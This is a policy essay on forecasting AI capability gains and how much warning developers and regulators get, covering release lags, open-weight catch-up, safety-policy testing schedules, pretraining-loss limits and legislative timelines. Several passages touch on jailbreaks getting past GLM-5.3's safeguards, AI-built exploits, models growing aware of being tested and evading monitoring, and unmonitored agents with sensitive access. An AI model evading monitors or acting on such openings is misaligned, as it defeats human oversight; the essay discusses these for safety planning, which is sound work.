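Release dates did better than compute on both two-step routes, including the most accurate one. A release date reflects everything that has improved by then, including algorithmic gains that a compute figure leaves out, so the forecaster doesn't have to estimate an efficiency rate or risk counting a gain twice. The result is based on few leading models and on test periods as short as two months, so it is weak evidence about longer forecasts.

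When the researchers related scores to a single measure across all models instead of just the leaders, the order reversed, with an error of 0.102 for compute and 0.146 for release date. This makes sense because developers release small and large models in the same month, so the date doesn't distinguish between them. For an open-weight developer or a smaller company, a forecaster should prefer compute where the figure is public.

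The training compute of the leading models usually isn't public, which favours forecasting from dates. A dated trend works better when models already do part of a task, scores are still well below the test's maximum, and nobody expects the causes of progress to change within the forecast period. Epoch AI's comparison of eight trend curves fits these conditions. Epoch AI judged the curves mainly by how well they predicted scores six months ahead and never tested them beyond twelve months, so there is much less evidence to support an 18-month extrapolation.

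A compute forecast is better than a trend in scores over time when no model has shown the ability, since there is no trend to extend. It is also better when someone knows that the inputs are about to change. If governments agree to cap training runs or chip supply tightens, a forecaster using compute can lower the growth rate g as soon as the change is announced, while a trend in scores keeps its old slope until new scores correct it, perhaps a year later. A laboratory also knows the size and schedule of its own next run. If that run will use three times the compute and finish in May, the laboratory can check whether it will reach the forecast amount of compute without using an industry growth rate.

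*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, recommends comparing several independent trends and treating disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. Here disagreement can also help a forecaster find mistakes. If the compute conversion gives ten months and the dated trend gives five, the forecaster has probably counted only training compute. If the conversion gives two months and the trend gives five, a likely cause is that the forecaster counted post-training twice, because the efficiency rate already included it.

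## When the clock starts and when it stops

Compute forecasts and dated trends both predict when some developer will first have a model with a given ability. A regulator may not hear of the forecast until weeks after someone could have made it, which makes the useful warning shorter than the calculated one. The regulator may also be worried about a harm that cannot begin until months after the model exists, which makes the useful warning longer.

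The stages usually come in this order:

1. A developer finishes training the reference model, the most compute-intensive one the forecasters use.
2. Forecasters test that model, make a forecast and share it.
3. A developer starts the next large training run and finishes it.
4. The developer post-trains the new model.
5. The developer's own staff use it.
6. The developer releases it, sometimes to approved users first.
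7. Other developers match it, and one of them publishes weights that anyone can download.

The warning-time formula measures the time from the end of the reference model's training to the end of the next model's. In practice the stages overlap. A developer may start the next run before anyone has made a forecast, and staff may use early versions of a model while post-training continues.

### Before the regulator sees the forecast

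Forecasters have to test the reference model, fit their curves and write up the result. Outside tests of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Zhipu AI released in August 2026, give an idea of how long this takes. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its assessment of the model's hacking abilities on 17 September. Anthropic's assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), came out on 29 September, and Epoch AI's followed on 16 October. The public waited between a few weeks and two and a half months for these results, although anyone could download the model. Forecasters would need to run similar tests and then make a prediction from the results.

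Suppose a developer finishes a reference model on 1 January, and forecasters expect a dangerous ability to appear at four times that model's effective compute. Effective compute is growing 15-fold a year, so the forecast gives six months' warning, until around 1 July. Testing takes five weeks. Writing the forecast, checking it and removing confidential details takes another three and a half. The regulator reads it on 1 March, four months before the ability is expected.

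By the time the forecast is published, effective compute has grown by a factor of about 1.6, so the ability requires only a further 2.5-fold increase, although the document still gives the figure as fourfold. A regulator who counts six months from publication will expect the ability on 1 September, two months later than the forecast implies. Forecasters can prevent this mistake by printing the date the reference model finished training.

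A two-month delay uses up a third of a six-month warning. At the same growth rate, a forecast that covers a hundredfold increase in effective compute gives 20 months of warning, and the delay uses up only a tenth of that. If effective compute grew 50-fold a year, a forecast that covers a twofold increase would give just over two months, and the delay would use up nearly all of it.

Some forecasts never reach a regulator. The developer is usually in the best position to make one, because it knows the size, data and methods of its next run. Kaplan writes that pretraining loss can predict how strong a model will be after pretraining, and that laboratories rarely share such data. According to 机器之心, Pachocki values loss partly because a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. A developer that keeps this information to itself may have several months to prepare while the regulator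 has no time at all.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers a partial remedy by proposing three things to publish: the share of its AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. None of these is a forecast of the next model's capabilities, though the compute figures might reveal preparations for a large run. The company also plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its own risk assessment teams have. That could shorten the delay considerably if the evaluators are allowed to tell a regulator what they see. However, METR had deep access to Anthropic and still could not publish most of its best evidence.

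A regulator has fewer options once a training run is under way. If the next run in the example takes four months, it starts on 1 March, the day the regulator reads the forecast. Before that day, the developer could have postponed the run or changed its training data fairly easily. Afterwards, it would have to interrupt a run that occupies a large part of its chips. A nine-month run, about the longest that Epoch AI thinks makes economic sense, would have begun the previous October, three months before the reference model was ready, so no forecast based on that model could have informed the decision to start.

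This timing makes it easier for a developer to wait before a run than during one. 机器之心 reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks and spend the time on security and alignment research. Six weeks is a quarter of the six-month warning in the example, and almost as much time as the regulator lost to testing and publication.

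### Finished, in use and unreleased

The charts Anthropic published in December 2026 include three models it had not released. 机器之心 gives their scores on AECI, Anthropic's capability index, and the gaps below are calculated from those scores.

| Internal model | Score | First released Claude model to match it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | 175.8 | Opus 5.5 (177.4), September | less than two months |
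| September 2026 | 181.8 | none by 4 December | more than two months |
| November 2026 | 186.3 | none by 4 December | still open |

Anthropic's best released model, Fable 5.2, scores 179.4. 机器之心 dates it to September, but Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November. By then Anthropic had had a stronger model for at least five weeks. Kaplan confirmed that the November model, which has the lowest loss, is the strongest Anthropic uses internally.

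The charts also suggest roughly how long it takes to turn a pretrained model into a product. The August internal model had a pretraining loss of 0.238, and Fable 5.2 has 0.237. If Anthropic built Fable 5.2 on a base model from about that time, post-training and testing took about three months. This is only a guess, because two different base models can have almost the same loss.

Outside forecasters also start behind the laboratories, which have more advanced models they haven't released. The score of Anthropic's released models rose by 9.5 points in the five months between Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.2 in November. At that rate, the November internal model's lead of 6.9 points over Fable 5.2 equals about three and a half months of progress. If an outsider correctly predicts an ability six months of progress beyond Fable 5.2, Anthropic would reach it in about two and a half months, starting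 from its internal model. OpenAI's position looks similar. Its unreleased November model has a loss of 0.732 on the company's own code, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. At 0.156 a year, the rate that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found for OpenAI's loss since February 2026, that difference equals a little over two months of progress.

Long gaps between having a model and releasing it have happened before. The data published with Epoch AI's study of open models lists a publication date of 20 December 2024 for OpenAI's o3, but the version Epoch AI tested came out 117 days later, on 16 April 2025. The gap depends on the developer's choices about testing, price and competition, so it can't be assumed to stay at two or four months.

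Staff get real use out of a model before its release. Anthropic says that in pre-release testing, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Amodei has suggested a cooling-off period, in which a developer would wait some days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on AI capabilities. According to 机器之心, this would give evaluators time to test the model first. The wait would also give people worried about internal use extra days of warning, which a slow public release does not.

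A release can happen in steps. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic was more cautious with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, giving it only to trusted defenders through Project Glasswing. The defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. In June, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, which has the same pretraining loss as Mythos Preview (0.250). The defenders therefore had about two months' head start on ordinary customers.

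### How long downloadable models take to catch up

Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that open-weight models were about three months behind the public frontier at the start of December 2026. The lag for each open model is the time between the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as well on a general index and the day the open model's weights came out. On 4 November, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, which it had matched.

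By 3 December the same model was 93 days behind, because a month had passed without a better open model replacing it. The lag grows by a day every day and drops when someone publishes stronger weights, so it depends on when a researcher measures it. Lags at launch have also varied. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind.

In cybersecurity the gap is wider. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared GLM-5.3 with closed models on Epoch AI's index of hacking tests in October 2026. GLM-5.3 matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Other measurements have found both shorter and longer gaps.

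| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General index, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| Barry | Hacking tests, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks, mid-2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks, mid-2026 | just under 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
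| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. Barry's comparison came out before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were released, so it does not include that model. A model can also nearly match the leading models overall but be well behind them in one field. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, probably had the strongest hacking abilities of any open-weight model at its release but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

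The measured lag also depends on how catching up is defined. Epoch AI resampled its benchmark scores many times and counted an open model as level with a closed one if it did better in at least 5% of the resamples. When Epoch instead required the open model's central estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose from four months to six.

*How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a much larger gap between open and closed models on those whose questions are private. Epoch AI suggests that open-model developers may tune their models more aggressively to public tests. If so, the private results are a better guide to what the models can do on unpublished problems.

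How far open-weight models lag behind the frontier also depends on the length of the task. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short tasks and also let them attack simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it ran fewer tests of that kind.

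The long simulations and the private tests are probably more relevant to an attack on a real organisation, and both give longer lags. Planning on the longest figure would still be risky, because the lag in cybersecurity has been shrinking. AISI had measured it at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On Epoch AI's general index, however, the lag has grown slightly, from an average of three months before October 2025 to four in early 2026.

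A particular ability can also spread before an open model catches up overall. Fasano and colleagues describe Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) from start to finish by itself. GLM-5.3, released about four months later, could also build exploits from start to finish. Attackers could gain something new from it even if it was worse than Mythos Preview overall, or at hacking in general. A regulator worried about one threshold should ask when an open model will cross it, rather than when open models will catch up overall.

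All these lags start when a closed model is released, except where the developer gave limited access first. The time from the end of training to the first downloadable copy also includes the months the developer spent on post-training, testing and internal use.

### Choosing an end point

The regulator in the earlier example reads the six-month forecast on 1 March, and the run ends on 1 July. I assume that post-training takes one month, that staff then use the model for two months before release, and that broad economic effects appear a year after release. The one month and the one year are only illustrations, but two months of internal use is roughly in line with the recent cases at Anthropic. The lags for open weights come from Raschka and Barry.

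| Danger | The clock stops when | Date | Warning left on 1 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from internal use | staff start to use the model | 1 August | 5 months |
| Misuse by customers | the developer releases it | 1 October | 7 months |
| Misuse without safeguards, general lag | weights appear 3 months later | 1 January | 10 months |
| Misuse without safeguards, cybersecurity lag | weights appear 6 to 7 months later | 1 April to 1 May | 13 to 14 months |
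| Economic effects | many firms have adopted it | 1 October of the next year | 19 months |

The same forecast therefore gives anywhere from five months to more than eighteen months. The regulator from the opening section, who needed eighteen months to bring a rule into force, would be in time only for the economic effects.

A model used only inside the company can still speed up AI research, or act against its developer's wishes while it has access to the company's systems. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, lists among its topics "an instance of unmonitored unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources". For these dangers, even five months may overstate the time available, because staff can start using a model before post-training ends. A regulator who waits for a release announcement would learn of the model two months after the danger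 began.

The clock for misuse by customers starts at release, but how far they can misuse the model depends on its safeguards and on who gets access. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never got past those of the protected Claude models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, competes with Zhipu, which makes GLM, so it has an interest in that comparison. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a similar result from the non-profit SaferAI, in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the hazardous hacking and biology tasks.

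**Misuse without safeguards.** Once the weights are public, a developer can no longer monitor or ban users, who can often train away the model's refusals. The relevant date is therefore the day the weights become available to download, which may differ from the launch date. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as an online service on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). For those twelve days, Moonshot could still have cut off a customer.

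Harm can follow quickly after that. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the model GLM-5.3 a set of Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model worked out the flaws behind the fixes and built attacks on six Firefox releases, using about $1,000 of compute per release. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October 2026, about two months after GLM-5.3 came out, as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. The timing alone doesn't show that open models were responsible, since closed models had also improved and defenders were using AI to look for flaws too.

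The extra months before downloadable weights appear are more useful than the same number of months at the start, because people can by then test a closed model that has the ability. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models. In the example, a regulator could take small steps in March based on the forecast, wait for the October release to confirm that the ability is real, and still have three to seven months before anyone could download a model that has it.

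That time is not guaranteed. The lag disappears if an open-weight developer reaches the ability first, because people can download the model almost as soon as it is released. If someone steals the weights from the developer in July, people can start misusing the model without safeguards before the public has heard of it.

Economic effects depend on firms buying the model, connecting it to their systems and changing how people work, none of which a compute forecast predicts. They also depend on price, which open models can lower. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack cost about $85 to run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheapest model also got less far. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer's graphics card match the frontier within a year. A labour ministry might therefore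 have well over a year to prepare for effects across the economy, but much less for effects on the developer's own programmers, whose work can change as soon as internal use begins.

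## What laboratories need time for

A developer usually gets the longest warning. In the earlier example, its staff start using the new model seven months after the reference model is ready. By then the developer may need to have built and run tests for the new ability, checked its safeguards, secured the model's weights against theft and set up monitoring of internal use.

Few public figures show how long these jobs take, and most come from Anthropic. Each figure is based on when one company started and finished a job, so another laboratory might be much faster or slower.

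### How long the preparations take

The best figure for how long it takes to build a test comes from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research. In a call for proposals due in April 2025, it expected grants for new tests and for research on testing to last six months to two years. Some of the tests may have been ready before their grants ended.

A finished test can also go out of date quickly. Government institutes used tests from the foundation's previous call, made in November 2023, to examine Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release. On one of them, LAB-Bench, which covers practical biology research, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet already did at least as well as humans in two of the five categories. A laboratory that needs a year to build a test must therefore design it for the models that will exist a year later. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, those models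 will have 15 times as much as today's best.

Running the tests takes less time than building them, but how much less depends on the model. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes its members' practices. A developer may begin by comparing the new model's benchmark scores with those of a model it has already judged safe, which is fairly quick. If the comparison is inconclusive, experts can test the model for a specific skill whose lack would hold an attacker back. They can also have novices work through a simulated attack, some with the model's help and some without. A strong model is more likely to need these slower tests, so testing tends to take longest for the most dangerous models. The nearest public guide to the total time is the outside testing of GLM-5.3, whose results appeared between a few weeks and two and a half months after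 the model's release.

Developers check safeguards by red-teaming, in which people or programs attack the model to find ways past its protections. In 2023 Anthropic expected this to take experts at least "many dozens of hours" per topic, which a small team could fit into a few weeks. Building a better way to red-team took much longer. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 19 February 2026 the company set a goal of developing an internal method that finds at least as many ways past its biological and chemical weapons safeguards as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for such discoveries. The company finished on 6 October, seven and a half months later and almost three months ahead of its target. It had warned at the start that progress on this research problem would be hard to predict.

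Protecting model weights from theft seems to take longest. When Anthropic published its first safety policy in September 2023, it was already preparing the protections it called ASL-3, which were meant to make theft by criminals unlikely and to make theft expensive even for states. It activated them in May 2025, 20 months later. The work may have taken less time, since the company didn't need the protections until it had a model that required them. Anthropic now recommends stronger security, which should withstand even well-resourced attackers, for models that can automate AI research. No comparable figure exists for how long that security takes to build.

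There is also no good public estimate of how long monitoring takes to set up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes an "eyes on everything" goal: the company would log all its critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. Much of this is ordinary engineering that a laboratory can begin without waiting for a forecast.

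Outside review adds some time at the end. Under the same policy, Anthropic asks external reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving a risk report.

A laboratory can do many of these jobs at once, so it needn't add their durations together. But it may not know in advance how long any one of them will take. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (CyberScoop, 2026) reports that Amodei might extend the six-week delay if Anthropic's progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory by January. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its protections can keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

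### Tests scheduled by compute

Some laboratories have tied their testing to effective compute, the same measure that forecasters use. In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to testing its models for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

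A model tested at intervals can become dangerous between two tests. Anthropic therefore designed its tests to raise an alarm when a model would still need about six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. It deliberately made this margin larger than the fourfold increase in effective compute between tests.

Suppose the alarm level is at 1 unit of effective compute and the dangerous level is at 6. A model tested just below 1 passes. The next test, just below 4, raises the alarm with a factor of only about 1.5 left before the dangerous level. If a test falls exactly at 1, the full factor of 6 is left. The remaining factor averages 3 if the alarm level is equally likely to fall anywhere between two tests on a logarithmic scale.

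The table converts these factors into months with the warning-time formula. Anthropic did not publish these conversions. The rates of 9 and 81 come from an illustration in the company's 2026 policy, in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year. Doubling the pace squares the yearly factor of 9, giving 81.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Months between fourfold tests | Shortest notice after an alarm | Average notice | Longest notice |
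|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 10.3 | 3.0 | 8.2 | 13.4 |
| 9× | 7.6 | 2.2 | 6.0 | 9.8 |
| 15× | 6.1 | 1.8 | 4.9 | 7.9 |
| 50× | 4.3 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| 81× | 3.8 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 4.9 |

At ninefold growth, a laboratory that needs six weeks to improve its security would finish in time even with the shortest notice. If the pace doubles, as METR estimates it has at Anthropic, the shortest notice is about 34 days and the same work would finish about a week late. Anthropic spent seven and a half months on its red-teaming method, which is longer than the average notice at either pace. Guaranteeing that much notice with tests at every fourfold increase in compute would require a margin of about 16-fold at the slower pace and 63-fold at the faster one. No row of the table gives enough notice for a 20-month security programme.

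The three-monthly tests would help if progress were smooth and testers always had the newest model. The shortest notice would then be three months less than the longest, or 6.8 months at ninefold growth and 1.9 months at 81-fold growth. But a large training run can add a factor of four in much less time than the yearly rate suggests, so a laboratory also needs to test during the run. Those results are harder to interpret because the model hasn't yet had its full post-training.

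Testing more often is an easier way to lengthen the notice than widening the margin. Anthropic suggested in 2023 that higher levels of risk might call for a test at every doubling. With the same sixfold margin, the shortest notice would then be six months at ninefold growth and three months at 81-fold growth. At the faster pace, however, a doubling takes less than two months, so if a thorough round of tests takes as long as some of the GLM-5.3 assessments did, it would still be running when the next was due.

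Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, the margin was meant to let training continue safely during the tests, and the company didn't expect it to cover all its preparations. If a test showed warning signs and the necessary protections weren't ready, Anthropic had committed to pause training until they were, and to plan its finances so that it could afford to. A short warning would then delay Anthropic and cost it money, but would not leave it with a dangerous model and no protections.

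### From fixed intervals to risk reports

Version 2.0, from October 2024, kept the fourfold interval but lengthened the three-month interval to six months. That gave testers more time for each round but left a longer gap between rounds. At 81-fold annual growth, effective compute increases ninefold in six months, so a laboratory that relied on the calendar alone could pass through the whole sixfold margin between two tests.

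Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, schedules reports by calendar time instead of scheduling tests by compute. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. If it finds between reports that it is using such a model internally, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. It must also publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those already analysed.

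This arrangement can respond to a jump in capability that a measure of compute would miss, such as one from a new kind of reinforcement learning. But it depends more on judgement, because someone at Anthropic has to decide what counts as "significantly". The 30 days also start when the company reaches that conclusion, and by then its staff are already using the model.

Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite went well beyond the timing of tests. It argues that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which protections will be enough. It now asks developers to make a strong overall argument that a model is safe. Anthropic has also dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its competitors do, because it worries that if careful developers stop, the least careful will set the pace. It still commits to delay if it has a clear lead in highly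 capable models, and says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

The argument about competitors is reasonable, but the change makes forecasts more important. Under the old policy, a laboratory that ran out of time to prepare had promised to stop and finish its preparations. Without that promise, it has to start preparing early enough or persuade its competitors to slow down too.

### Holding pretraining loss fixed

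Pachocki proposed such a joint slowdown when he published OpenAI's loss figures in November 2026. Developers would agree on common limits, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example of a milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers use that technique to look for signs of bad intentions in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

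A common limit is more attractive than a deadline because nobody knows how long such research will take. A laboratory with a six-month forecast has to hope that six months is enough. Under a common limit, laboratories wait until the research is done before starting the next stage of pretraining.

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when loss on OpenAI's text reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but he does not know which ones. He also expects current methods of auditing models to get worse and models to become more aware of being tested. OpenAI's unreleased November model has a loss of 0.732. If loss keeps falling at the pace since February 2026, 0.156 a year, the company would enter that range after about two and a half months and leave it after four. At the earlier pace of 0.022 a year, it would have had between 17 and 28 months. Neither OpenAI nor METR published this conversion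 from loss to months. On the recent trend, developers have less time to agree on a limit than Anthropic needed for its red-teaming method.

Loss has an advantage over raw compute as the basis for a limit. A developer can train a much better model without more compute, as Anthropic did in 2026, but better pretraining methods still lower the loss. Mowshowitz quotes a METR staff member who prefers loss for this reason but doubts that it is exactly the right measure.

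Losses are harder to compare between laboratories. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two developers' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 150 nats. If one tokenizer splits the passage into 150 tokens and the other into 200, the losses per token are 1.0 and 0.75. A limit that stops developers once their loss per token falls below 0.8 would stop the second developer but not the first. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this difference, provided that everyone used the same text.

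Kaplan welcomes the idea of shared measures but objects to a limit based on loss. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report by oaoage, summarises his three objections. The first is that loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, so a model can become much more capable without approaching the limit. The second is that developers can change the measured loss by changing how they train a model or format the test. The third is that a limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

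Kaplan would rather combine measures of overall capability, models' ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This would capture gains that don't show up in loss, but a capability score depends on which tests are chosen and how hard the developer tries to get good results. Anthropic has not yet turned the idea into a rule. In October it planned to produce a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

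The AI Futures Project supports the limit despite sharing some of these worries. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) considers a simple version in which developers train no model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. It concludes that this version would help, though less than other ways of slowing down, and could be part of a better scheme.

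Larsen and colleagues use an extreme example to show how easily a developer could cheat. A model that never produces the letter Z gives zero probability to any text that contains one, so its measured loss is infinite even though it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick at once, but a developer might find subtler ones, such as training on data that raises the measured loss without much harming the model's abilities. Auditors would need to inspect the training methods and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out its full abilities. Larsen and colleagues think a competent third party could catch the worst abuses and improve the rules over time, but Pachocki's proposal does not name one.

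### What laboratories would do during the pause

The disagreement is partly about how far a model can improve without better pretraining. Pachocki sees progress in pretraining as the main source of surprising new capabilities, so a limit on loss should hold back most of them. He acknowledges that the limit doesn't cover advances made outside pretraining. Kaplan expects a limit to shift effort into reinforcement learning. Lorica reports another concern from Anthropic, that laboratories could use the time to find better ways to train models. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's base models into superhuman AI researchers. Those systems could then help build even more capable ones without breaking the limit.

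Ivanov estimates that about 52% of recent progress in open-weight models would have continued if base models had stopped improving. If the same share held for a frontier laboratory under a limit, an ability six months away would arrive after roughly eleven and a half months. Ivanov's interval of 35% to 75% gives a range of 8 to 17 months. At the central estimate, there would be time for a seven-and-a-half-month project that would not have fit in six months. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because the estimate covers a period when developers had no special reason to move effort out of pretraining.

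Kaplan thinks that shift could make a limit on loss alone counterproductive. Larsen and colleagues think it shows only that the limit is incomplete, and they would add restrictions on other kinds of progress later. Which view is right depends on whether reinforcement learning produces more dangerous models than pretraining does at the same level of ability. Kaplan has a point that gains from reinforcement learning are harder to predict, since no scaling law for loss covers them. But laboratories are already expanding reinforcement learning without any limit on pretraining, so a cap would leave them less time than they have now only if it sped up that expansion considerably.

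Research on pretraining would continue too. Larsen and colleagues call the resulting stock of discovered but unused methods an overhang. Someone could steal those methods or leak them to a developer outside the agreement. A company that broke the limit, or waited for it to end, could also use them all in its next run and return to something close to the old trend. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict research on pretraining methods as well as training runs, although the restriction on research would be harder to enforce. They note that almost every way of slowing AI development creates some overhang, but they think the delay is still worthwhile unless the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time does good.

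An overhang would also make it harder to test the first models after the pause. If available compute and pretraining methods each improved threefold during a year-long limit, the next run could use nine times the effective compute of the last run before the limit. That single jump would exceed the sixfold margin in Anthropic's original policy. Pachocki envisages a series of limits instead of one, so developers could raise the ceiling slightly each time and test the new models before raising it again.

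## What regulators and legislatures need time for

A developer can put staff on a problem the same day it receives a worrying forecast, but a government may first need a law that lets it act, and then detailed rules and people to enforce them. The hypothetical regulator in the opening section needed eighteen months, which is about right for an American state but far too short for the European Union.

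### From proposal to first duty

Someone proposes a law, a legislature adopts it, it enters into force, and companies have to comply, often much later. News reports tend to focus on adoption, but the law may have little effect before the compliance date unless companies act early.

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems by risk and general-purpose models by capability. General-purpose models include the language models that compute forecasts cover. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in April 2021, and the Parliament and the member states' Council finished adopting it in May 2024. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the law firm Cooley. The first eight bans, on practices such as social scoring, took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. Duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the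 Commission could not enforce them for another year.

Measuring from 2021 overstates how long the rules on general-purpose models took. *AI Act*, a timeline by the European Parliament's research service, explains that the Parliament and the Council added them during the negotiations. Even so, 26 months passed between adoption and the first day of enforcement.

The EU has since postponed other parts of the Act. The Commission proposed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026) records the law's adoption on 29 June 2026. The amendment moved the start of the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, from August 2026 to December 2027. Rules for high-risk AI built into products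 now start in August 2028.

The postponement is a useful test of how fast the EU can legislate when it has to. The old rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, and the Council of the EU's press release *Artificial Intelligence* describes this part of the package as having had the "utmost priority". The Omnibus still took 222 days to adopt and entered into force only six days before the deadline. Lawmakers also added a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December 2026. They can therefore add a new rule to a bill already in progress, but this one still took effect a year after the bill was proposed.

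American states have been faster. State senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 53 in January 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. But California had already debated a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Wiener introduced in February 2024 and Newsom vetoed that September. The state took 23 months from the introduction of SB 1047 to the date SB 53 took effect.

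New York lawmakers introduced the similar RAISE Act in March 2025 and passed it in June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 was signed in July 2026 and takes effect on the same day. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, but the audits don't start until 2028.

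Congress has passed nothing comparable. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, it increases 58-fold in that time, so the first models the evaluators examined would be far stronger than the ones that prompted the law.

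A fourfold forecast gives roughly four to ten months of warning, depending on how much software progress one counts. The table compares that warning with the durations of these cases, calculated from their dates.

| Measure | Proposed | Adopted | In force | Duty applies | Months from proposal to duty | Fits the warning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, first bans | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2024 | February 2025 | 45 | No |
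| EU AI Act, enforcement for general-purpose models | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2024 | August 2026 | 63 | No |
| EU AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2024 | December 2027 | 79 | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk AI in products | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2024 | August 2028 | 87 | No |
| EU Omnibus, postponement | November 2025 | June 2026 | July 2026 | July 2026 | 8 | Only a long one |
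| EU Omnibus, new ban | November 2025 | June 2026 | July 2026 | December 2026 | 12 | No |
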